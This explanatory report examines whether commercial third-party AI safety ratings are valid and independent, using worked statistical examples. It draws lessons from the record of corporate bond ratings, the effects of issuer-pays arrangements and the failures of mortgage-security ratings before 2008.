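# Independence and Validity of Third-Party Commercial AI Safety Ratings

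## What an AI safety rating is and how to test one

An AI safety rating is a published grade, score or rank that summarises an outsider's judgement of how safe an AI product is, or how responsibly the company behind it behaves. Such ratings are only a few years old, but similar businesses are older. Credit rating agencies have graded bonds for more than a century, auditors sign off on company accounts, and security firms score how exposed a business looks to hackers. In each case the seller knows more than the buyer, who has no practical way to check, so a third party offers to check on the buyer's behalf.

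Whether to believe an AI safety rating depends on whether it tracks the harm it is meant to indicate and whether the rater is free to report bad results. Both questions break down into smaller ones, some of which have quite exact answers.

The rated party is the company whose product, debt or conduct the rating covers. In AI it is often a developer, a company that trains models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It can also be a company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model. An evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices.

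*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, policymakers, investors and insurers as needing a way to check developers' safety promises. They do not all need the same information. A buyer choosing between two models only has to know which is safer. A ranking is not enough for an insurer, which has to estimate how often things go wrong and how much they cost in order to set a premium. A regulator usually wants to know whether a product meets some standard, and an investor whether a company is heading for a loss that the market has not noticed. Insurers already make some use of ratings. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, said that a safety certificate had allowed "leading insurers" to write AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

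### Five things that pass for a rating

A leaderboard ranks many models on the same test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, publishes one that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI launched another that ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to break their safeguards reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

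A safety score is a number for a single product. Security vendors are the main source of these scores and usually rank them. CalypsoAI, for instance, has published an index of how well models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads). A higher score on that index means a safer model, the reverse of the Risk Index.

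A certificate is a yes-or-no finding that a company or product met a written standard. The best-known one for AI agents is AIUC-1, from the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that also deals in insurance. The firms Schellman and BSI audit applicants against it. Accredited bodies also certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks how it works in practice, and the certificate lasts three years with annual checks. Because the certificate covers how a company manages AI, a certified company can still ship a model that fails badly.

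An audit is an examination in which a qualified party compares an organisation's records, technology and claims with a standard. It may end in a certificate or in a long report with no grade. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional division. In a first-party audit a company examines its own products, in a second-party audit a contractual partner such as a customer examines them or hires someone to do so, and in a third-party audit an ostensibly independent body does. The paper adds that people disagree about where a consultant hired by the company belongs, which is a good reason to ask about the arrangement and ignore the label. For the most advanced AI models, nonprofits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do most of this work, with access granted by agreement with the developers.

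Finally, a company report card grades conduct. The most widely quoted is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Another, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores twelve developers' written safety plans in 780 judgements and prints the supporting quotes and reasoning for each, so outsiders can dispute any of them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs in use, a limit that applies to every report card.

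These are easy to confuse because a certificate rests on an audit and a leaderboard rests on a set of scores. The most serious mistake is probably to misidentify what was rated, by treating a company's grade as a grade for its product or an grade for last spring's model as a grade for the current one. A buyer who does this still doesn't know how the product on offer would rate. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

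### Does the score measure the right thing?

Construct validity is whether a score measures what it is named for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the large developers' industry body, gives the example of a test of biological weapons risk that consists of questions about pathogens. A high score on these questions alone can't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon or only has textbook knowledge of microbiology.

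A precisely defined safety rating can still fail to measure safety. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". Two testers using this definition would agree on every case, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. The flaws in real scores are less obvious. Many scores count how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is reasonable to measure, but a model can refuse every such request and still delete a customer's files by accident.

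*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises the prior question of whether refusals on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, measure a single property of a model. Averaging them into one number assumes that one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests, and nothing else, drives the model's answers. If a model refuses questions about explosives for one reason and questions about fraud for another, the average may not describe anything in the model.

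*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) credits Salaudeen and colleagues with the argument that broader claims about a score need stronger evidence. An accurate count is enough to support "This model refused 96 of these 100 requests," but it does little to support "This model is safe for schools," which needs much more evidence.

AI raters most often quote the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. This rate depends on the requests, the attacker's resources and the judge (a person or another model) who decides what counts as success, as well as on the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of the rate to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another. The number of tries alone can outweigh the other factors. If an attack on a model works one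 time in ten, a tester who tries it once per request will report a rate of about 10%, while a tester who makes twenty independent tries per request and counts any success will report about 88%.

### Does it predict anything?

A rating has predictive validity if worse-rated parties later suffer the event it is meant to predict more often than better-rated ones. This is the most demanding test because it requires a record of what happened after the rating came out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question for AI as whether a score predicts how a system performs in real use.

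The usual measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had been rated worse than a randomly chosen non-failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a rater might score five models out of 100, with higher meaning safer, and two of them might cause a serious incident in the following year.

| Model | Safety score | Incident within a year |
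|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | No |
| B | 80 | No |
| C | 70 | Yes |
| D | 60 | No |
| E | 40 | Yes |

Two failures and three non-failures make six pairs. E scored below A, B and D, so the rater ordered those three pairs correctly. C scored below A and B, so those two pairs are also correct. But C scored above D, which did not fail, so the sixth pair is wrong. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Credit analysts often prefer the accuracy ratio, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so that guessing scores zero. Here it is 0.67.

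With only five models, an AUC of 0.83 is very weak evidence that the ratings predict incidents. There are ten ways to pick which two of the five fail, and two of the ten give an AUC of 0.83 or better, so a rater who assigned scores at random would do this well one time in five. If B had caused the incident instead of C, that one change would have lowered the AUC to 0.67. Bond raters can draw on thousands of borrowers and decades of defaults, far more data than is available to anyone rating a dozen AI developers.

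The AUC also depends only on order, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether events happen as often as each grade implies. If a grade implies a 5% chance of an incident within a year, about five in a hundred products with that grade should have one in that time. Suppose the rater above had given models A to E probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%. The order and the AUC would be unchanged, but the probabilities add up to about 0.2 expected incidents, and there were two. The ratings would still have helped a buyer choose among the five models, but an insurer who priced policies on those probabilities could have lost a lot of money.

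Both measures must be interpreted using the base rate, which is how common the event is among all rated parties. When an event is rare, even a good rating produces mostly false alarms. For example, if ten of 1,000 AI agents will cause a serious incident this year, a rater might flag the 100 that look riskiest and catch eight of the ten. This rater is excellent, because a flagged agent is about 36 times as likely to cause a serious incident as an unflagged one. Still, 92 of the 100 flagged agents will cause no serious incident. A rater who passed every agent would be right 99% of the time but catch none of the ten.

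Base rates also matter within a score, because a test that weights every kind of harmful request equally ignores how often people make each kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of each kind of request that the model fails to refuse by that kind's share of real traffic. In their illustration, an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Weighted by how common each kind was in a collection of real conversations, this is roughly one unrefused request per 90,000 conversational queries for self-harm and one per 15,000 for hate. The failure rate for hate is about twice that for self-harm, but the exposure is about six times as high. The correction makes the large assumption that test requests resemble what people really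 type, and it leaves out how bad each harm is.

Where there are too few incidents to test a rating's predictions, people instead check how closely different raters' scores of the same parties match. Measurement theorists pair this kind of agreement, called convergent validity, with discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things should not agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses both. Discriminant validity matters for safety ratings because a safety score that rises and falls with a model's general ability may just be measuring ability.

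If two raters rank the same models in opposite orders, they cannot both be right about the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because raters who use the same public test will agree whether or not the test is any good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly notes that a test can give the same score every time it is repeated and still miss much of what it should cover.

### Is the rater free to give bad news?

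Independence is harder to quantify. Splitting it into five questions helps, because a rater can do well on some and badly on others.

There are three ways to pay for a rating. Under issuer-pays, the rated party pays for its own rating, as most bond issuers do. Under user-pays, the people who rely on the rating pay for it, typically by subscription, but ratings leak, and readers who can get them free stop paying. Pooled or public payment takes the money from an industry-wide levy, a fund that a regulator runs, or taxes, so that no single company's fee depends on a single result. Brundage and colleagues report that a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers funds AI evaluators. They want fees that do not depend on findings, but concede that this is not enough, since the evaluator may still be thinking about the next contract. Some professions therefore monitor how much of a firm's income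 comes from one client, and usually treat 10% or 15% as the warning level. There are so few leading AI developers that an evaluator specialising in them could hardly stay below that level.

Who chooses the rater is a separate question from who pays, because a regulator could assign the auditor and bill the company. A rated party that chooses its own rater can go ratings shopping, which means seeking several ratings and using or publishing only the best. The published ratings will then be too favorable even if every rater is honest. By contrast, a rater issues an unsolicited rating without the rated party's request or payment. Most report cards and many leaderboards are unsolicited.

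Unsolicited raters work free of the developer's control, but they mostly see only what any customer sees. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine internal records or an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes engineering sense, but it lets the developer decide when and how deeply it is examined. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as mostly bespoke and confidential, so a reader often cannot tell whether an evaluator was free to publish. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a seller of hiring software, as a case where the audited company's influence over publication distorted what outsiders heard.

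A rater's other business and investments can create conflicts of interest. Gray Swan, a security company, sells both automated attack testing and software that blocks attacks, and its users include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A firm in that position has a reason to please its customers with favorable results, but also a reason to make models look weak, because that makes its blocking software seem more necessary. Accounting firms that audit a client and also sell it consulting have long faced a similar conflict. Many experts on advanced AI also hold equity in the companies they would be examining. Brundage and colleagues would bar these experts from leading audits of those companies but let them work on the audits if they disclose their holdings.

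A rated company can punish a rater for an unwelcome rating by hiring someone else the next year, but a careless or dishonest rating is harder to punish. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) sets out the standard theory from finance, which is that reputation keeps raters honest because a firm with many clients stands to lose more from one exposed lie than it could gain by telling it. The paper also lists the ways this can fail: one client's fees can be worth more to the firm than its reputation, a firm near its end has little reputation left to protect, and the market may never notice that the rating was wrong. The last of these is the serious one for AI. By the arithmetic above, if incidents are rare and only a handful of companies are rated, years could pass before anyone can distinguish a poor rater from an unlucky one. The alternative is to rely on courts and licensing bodies, though scholars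 disagree about how strict a rater's liability should be.

A rater can pass all five of these tests and still be no use to a buyer. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read customers' emails and move money. A university group with a public grant and no ties to any developer ranks models by how firmly they refuse questions about nerve agents. A vendor of security filters ranks the same models by how often a hidden instruction in an email hijacks them. Over the next year, the models near the bottom of the vendor's list are the ones that send money to thieves. The university's ranking was independent but didn't measure the risk the bank faced. The vendor does better business when every model looks vulnerable, so all its scores may be too low, but if they are too low by the same amount, the order the bank needs is unchanged.

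## Corporate bond ratings checked against defaults

A corporate bond is a loan that a company takes from many investors, and a bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the company is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the market. S&P has published records of what happened to the companies it rated since 1981, so outsiders can check its ratings against defaults, which no AI safety rating yet allows. In the 1970s the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies they rate, which gave researchers a rare chance to test whether who pays affects the rating.

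### What a letter grade claims

S&P's grades run from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC down to C, with D for default. Plus and minus signs split most of them into finer steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or above are "investment grade" and anything lower is "speculative grade". Many insurers and pension funds can hold only a limited amount of speculative-grade debt, so a company whose rating falls below BBB− pays more to borrow.

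*Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), S&P Global Ratings' annual study of its own record, describes ratings as a view of the rank order of default risk. S&P doesn't define a grade as a probability of default. It describes a CCC company, for example, only as "currently vulnerable to nonpayment". Default rates are calculated later by counting defaults.

S&P calculates its average default rates by grouping every company it rated on 1 January of a given year by grade and following each group for up to 15 years. It does the same for each starting year since 1981 and averages the results. The table shows those averages beside the results for the 2024 group.

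| Grade on 1 January | Companies, 2024 | Defaults during 2024 | Average default rate within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 7 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| AA | 285 | 0 | 0.02% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| A | 1,399 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.03% |
| BBB | 1,848 | 1 | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 1,190 | 2 | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 1,744 | 30 | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
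| CCC/C | 342 | 97 | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |

Default rates rise with almost every step down the scale. The exception is at the top, where AAA companies have defaulted slightly more often than AA companies over five- and ten-year periods. S&P attributes such irregularities to small samples, and only seven companies still had its AAA rating in 2024.

S&P also publishes transition tables, which show how often companies move from one grade to another. Of the companies rated BBB at the start of an average year, 87% still had that rating a year later, about 3% had moved up, nearly 4% had moved down without defaulting, and 0.14% had defaulted. The remaining 6% or so no longer had a rating. The record could miss some defaults among them, because a company in trouble may drop its rating before it fails. S&P tries to trace such companies, and they account for 14.8% of the defaults in its database.

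The 2024 figures are enough to calculate an AUC, which is the average, across all 130 defaulters, of the share of non-defaulters that had a better grade, counting ties as half. That share is 98% for a defaulter rated CCC/C, 84% for B, 62% for BB and 39% for the single BBB defaulter. The resulting AUC is about 0.94, equivalent to an accuracy ratio of 88%. S&P, which calls the accuracy ratio the Gini ratio, reports 89.4% for 2024. Its figure is probably slightly higher because it separates B+ companies from B− ones.

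That year's result was better than the long-run average, which is 82.9% for defaults within one year and 69.2% for defaults within seven. These averages correspond to AUCs of 0.91 and 0.85.

### How good the record is

Corporate bond ratings have a stronger predictive record than any other kind of commercial rating. S&P's database holds 3,556 defaults over 44 years, and the 2024 group alone contained 6,815 companies. With this many cases, one unexpected result hardly changes the accuracy ratio, unlike in the earlier example of five AI models. New cases also keep arriving. Defaults fell 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*, but there were still well over a hundred. S&P Global Ratings' *Credit Market Ratings Performance Research* (2026) counted 91 more by early November 2026.

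Smaller agencies' ratings can show the same general pattern. In KBRA's *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026), speculative-grade ratings had a ten-year default rate nearly 18 times that of investment-grade ones, compared with about 11 times in S&P's data. The higher ratio doesn't show that KBRA's ratings are better, because its study starts in 2011 and covers a different mix of borrowers.

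Default is also an unusually clear event, though identifying one can still require judgment. Bankruptcy filings and missed payments, which anyone can verify, made up about 41% of the defaults that S&P counted in 2024. The rest were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept materially less than it promised them. S&P decides whether a deal meets that description, so for most of that year's defaults, the firm that issued the rating also determined whether the company had defaulted.

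Distressed exchanges also make some defaults easy to predict. A company that completes one often gets a new rating of CCC+ or lower and then defaults again. The cinema chain AMC Entertainment defaulted three times in 2024, and repeat defaulters accounted for 31% of defaults in the first nine months of 2026. A rater needs little foresight to put a company near the bottom of the scale just after it has failed to pay its lenders in full. These predictions count fully toward the one-year accuracy ratio, so the seven-year ratio is probably a better measure of skill.

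Companies in the CCC/C group, the bottom of the scale, at the start of 2024 were about 56 times as likely to default that year as companies with higher grades, but 245 of the 342 did not default. The base-rate problem also arises in bond rating, even though the data are excellent.

### Calibration and speed

Bond ratings are much more reliable for ranking companies by risk than for estimating how many will default. BB companies defaulted less often than B companies in all three years from 2007 to 2009, but the default rate among B companies rose from 0.25% in 2007 to 4.09% in 2008 and 10.87% in 2009. An insurer that had priced its policies on the 2007 rate would have underestimated the 2009 rate by a factor of more than 40.

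The agencies answer that a grade describes how much economic stress a borrower could withstand. Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, notes that S&P ties AAA to surviving a downturn on the scale of the Great Depression. Under that definition, default rates should rise and fall with the economy, and they do. The definition is reasonable, but it means that many failures among companies with the same grade in a bad year don't by themselves show that the grade was wrong.

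The same letter rating has also meant different levels of risk for different kinds of debt. Treasury & Risk's *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) describes an academic study of 30 years of Moody's data. Among A-rated debt in that study, no governments defaulted, while 1.8% of corporate bonds and 27.2% of securities backed by mortgages and other loans did.

A more common complaint about corporate ratings is that downgrades come late. The median company that defaulted was rated B+ seven years before default and B− nine months before, and fell to CCC only about a month before. Some companies' ratings fall much faster. Milidonis, of the University of Cyprus, notes that the three big agencies still rated Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers investment grade days before they filed for bankruptcy. S&P rated SVB Financial, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, BBB a year before it defaulted in March 2023.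 In November 2026, S&P cut Ueno Bank of Paraguay directly from BB to D after the central bank intervened.

Market prices usually move before ratings do. Mandel quotes a July 2020 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which found that downgrades generally lag the cost of borrowing. Investors have often begun to demand a higher interest rate by the time the agency acts. Agencies are slow partly by choice, because a downgrade can force some funds to sell, and changing ratings every week would cause a lot of needless trading. Bond investors can tolerate the delay because they can watch the price as well as the rating. Nobody trades the safety of an AI model, so a buyer would have no such warning that a safety rating was out of date.

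### From charging investors to charging issuers

For most of their history the agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Nobody has established why they switched, but *How do the rating agencies earn their living?*, a question-and-answer piece reposted on a retirement forum, gives two plausible reasons. Fast photocopiers had become common, so investors could copy a ratings manual instead of buying it. Issuers were also willing to pay because they needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

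The four-year gap between the two switches created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P started halfway through. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. Afterwards they rose until there was no difference. Because Moody's was rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

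Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Consistent with a conflict of interest, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade.

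The study can't show whether the new payers bought better grades than they deserved, because it compares S&P with Moody's, and two agencies that agree may both be right or both be too generous. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that the higher ratings were also better. A company that hires an agency has a reason to share unpublished plans and figures, and some of that information will be good news. Bonsall compared agencies that adopted issuer-pays with agencies that still charged investors, before and after the change. The more optimistic ratings from the issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and those agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default.

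Bonsall has the more relevant test, since investors care whether the grade predicts default. But his explanation doesn't account very well for the link between fees and ratings. Weak companies may have more private information to share, but it isn't obvious why that would lead to more favorable ratings for the bonds that earn the agency the most in fees. Private information and the agency's interest in fees may both have influenced the ratings. There is strong evidence that payment changed the ratings, but it is much less clear that it made them worse.

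### Comparing raters with different payers

Later research compared agencies that operated at the same time. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a firm that charges its subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify companies at risk of default. Moody's preference for avoiding frequent changes could explain some of this difference, but its ratings still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia adjusted for it. Rapid Ratings also had the better accuracy ratio, which measures how well ratings rank companies by default risk. A preference for stability doesn't justify ranking companies less accurately.

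This comparison is limited because the two firms differ in much more than who pays them. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies, one at a time, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Which payment model appears to produce better ratings therefore depends on which issuer-paid agency is used in the comparison. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither model gives stricter or more accurate ratings, though Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

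Investor-paid agencies' advantage in speed may also have shrunk. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that they used to change their ratings first and issuer-paid agencies followed. After US reforms of the rating industry began in 2002, each group's rating changes helped predict the other's.

### What a new competitor does

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, examined whether coverage by Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rater, improved the ratings of S&P, an issuer-paid one. Egan-Jones began covering companies at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started rating it. After Egan-Jones started, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the company's credit risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, according to CFA Institute's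 digest of the work, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014).

The likely reason is that S&P wants to avoid embarrassment, since its customers can see which agency was right when Egan-Jones downgrades a company and S&P doesn't. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. If it chose companies that investors were starting to worry about, S&P might have been watching them more closely anyway.

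*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* used the same staggered coverage and found that a company's managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones was rating it. The effect was larger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings. S&P's ratings may therefore have improved partly because S&P had better information. Either way, the public benefited from Egan-Jones's ratings, even though only subscribers paid for them.

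A competitor that issuers pay could have the opposite effect, because issuers can threaten to switch to it. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's, using differences in its market share between industries and over time. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well.

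Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined this result and were not persuaded that Fitch was the cause. Fitch didn't gain market share at random, and if it grew fastest in industries that had high ratings for other reasons, its share and the ratings would rise together even if competition had no effect. Once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence that competition inflates corporate ratings is therefore much weaker than it appears from the first paper alone. Xia's result still isn't a reason to welcome every new rater, because Egan-Jones, unlike Fitch, didn't need the rated company's business.

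### The case for issuer-pays

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) sets out the view of issuer-pays critics that neither the fear of losing a reputation nor the fear of penalties is enough to keep agencies honest. Mandel's paper is one of the fuller replies. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, published it in July 2020, while advisers to the SEC were considering other ways to pay for ratings. The web version names no funder, so its readers can't tell whether a rating agency contributed. Disclosure tends to be fuller in academic journals. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, for example, Badoer, Demiroglu and James disclose that James had worked as a paid expert for S&P in litigation. Mandel's arguments deserve serious attention whoever paid for the paper, but a defence of letting the rated party pay would be more convincing with a statement about its own funding.

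Mandel's best argument is that issuer-pays lets agencies publish ratings for free. When he wrote, US households directly owned less than 7% of the $14 trillion in corporate bonds. They hold most of the rest through mutual funds, insurers and similar institutions, whose managers want their portfolios to look safe. Public ratings let households and regulators check on those managers much better than they could if the managers bought the ratings privately. Public ratings are also easier for academics and journalists to test.

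Investors have conflicts of interest too. When a company first sells a bond, a harsh rating benefits buyers because the bond will pay more interest. Once they own the bond, a downgrade lowers its value and makes their portfolio look worse. An agency that depends on a few large funds could therefore be pressured to rate too harshly or too generously. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased the ratings that participants gave. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and a laboratory experiment can't show how large the bias is at a real agency. But it is enough to rule out the idea that having users pay for ratings removes conflicts of interest altogether.

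Mandel answers the ratings shopping objection by arguing that most bond buyers want ratings from more than one agency, which leaves an issuer less room to pick the most lenient one. He also cites research in which investors demanded higher interest on bonds with inflated ratings. But the same research found that those bonds were more likely to default, so the ratings really were inflated, and investors protected themselves by not fully trusting them. A school choosing an AI tutor probably can't protect itself the way professional bond buyers can.

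His argument from reputation is less consistent. He writes that because the future is uncertain, nobody can judge agencies on how their ratings perform, only on whether they follow their published methods. Yet he defends their record before the 2008 crisis by showing that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years, which is a judgement on performance. Default tables exist to make that judgement possible. An agency could follow its published method perfectly and still rank companies no better than chance.

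In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop for ratings and that agencies inflate grades to win their business, but denies that removing this incentive would make ratings accurate. An agency with no reason to inflate grades can still be careless or use a poor rating model. The payment studies fit this view fairly well, since the gap between S&P and Fitch, both paid by issuers, is at least as striking as any gap between the payment models.

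Mandel also points out that the issuer-pays model works tolerably well outside finance. UL, founded in 1894, charges manufacturers to certify that electrical products meet safety standards, and many large retailers won't stock a product without its mark. For the model to work, he adds, the fees must be large enough to give the certifier a reason to protect its reputation. Large fees also give it a reason to keep the customer, but faults in a heater tend to show up sooner than faults in a bond, so carelessness is probably riskier for UL than for a bond rater.

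## Mortgage securities ratings before the 2008 crisis

Moody's, S&P and Fitch rate securities backed by home loans on the same letter scale they use for companies, and the bank that packages the loans pays for the rating. Before 2008 the agencies gave AAA, a grade that very few companies hold, to tens of thousands of these securities, then downgraded most of those issued later within a few years. Companies also pay the agencies to rate their bonds, and for decades, higher-rated corporate bonds have defaulted less often. Mortgage ratings differed mainly in the product, the amount of data behind it and how much money the agencies could make from rating it.

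### How risky loans became AAA securities

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. If every investor held an equal share of the pool, the security would be about as risky as the average loan. Banks instead cut the pool into tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are worthless. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies the same structure to a pool of bonds, loans or tranches of other securities.

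*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) explains tranching with two loans. Each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% × 10%), so it is a tenth as likely to fail as either loan. If the loans always default together, that chance is 10%, the same as for a single loan.

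Most real loans fall between these extremes. If *p* is each loan's chance of default and *ρ* is the correlation between defaults, the senior tranche fails with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between defaults | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The two figures in each row add up to 20% because tranching only moves risk between investors. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the risk of the senior tranche.

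Larger pools make the effect stronger. With three independent loans and three tranches, the safest tranche fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two-thirds of the money is in tranches safer than the loans themselves. A tranche's rating depends largely on the agency's estimate of how the loans' defaults relate to each other, an estimate it never has to make when rating a single company.

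### What happened to the ratings

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 alone, Moody's gave it to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day, according to the commission chairman's remarks at a hearing, reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The 2006 securities were worth $869 billion, and 83% of them later lost the AAA rating.

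CDOs built from mortgage securities and other consumer debt performed especially badly. Coval and colleagues cite a report that 27 of the 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 were downgraded to speculative grade. The commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It blamed faulty computer models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

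### Thin data and faulty models

Subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit, were a fairly new business. Lenders issued $96.8 billion of them in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, so there were few years of data on how these borrowers behaved and none from a nationwide fall in house prices.

Small errors in the data could cause large errors in the ratings. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years. In every pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6%, and the senior tranche absorbed any losses beyond that. The senior tranches earned AAA ratings and the middle ones BBB−. When they pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool into tranches, even its middle tranche earned AAA.

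When the bonds' chance of default rises from 5% to 7.5% in the simulation, their ratings would fall only from BB+ to BB−, but the middle tranche of the new pool falls from AAA to BBB−. At a 10% chance of default, that tranche loses half its expected value, while the senior tranche of an original pool loses only 0.01%. The simulation assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which is optimistic for mortgages made in the same years and often in the same places. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value held other structured products, up from 2.6% in 1998.

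The agencies also made plain mistakes. Investors at First Pacific Advisors learned on a call in March 2007 that Fitch's model assumed house prices would always rise. Moody's admitted in 2008 that it had given AAA ratings to billions of dollars of one kind of structured product because of a software bug.

Thin data and bad models could therefore have produced a disaster without any dishonesty. One shared mistake about house prices could have made nearly all the ratings too generous, so a lack of overly harsh ratings does not prove bias. Comparing the agency's ratings with the results of its own model is a better test.

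### Adjustments in the issuer's favor

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the share of each of 916 CDOs that a leading agency's model would allow as AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. They reported in their 2009 draft that the agency raised the model's figure in 84% of cases, and that the average change, counting cuts as well as increases, added AAA securities worth 12.1% of the deal.

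Analysts can reasonably adjust a model's result to account for experienced managers, insurance or other protections, but Griffin and Tang found that these didn't explain the agency's adjustments. The best predictor was how small a share of the deal the model allowed to be rated AAA. In the fifth of deals with the smallest share, an average of 42.6%, the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the largest, 85.3%, it added almost nothing. Very different deals therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size, which is useful to a bank that has to sell them.

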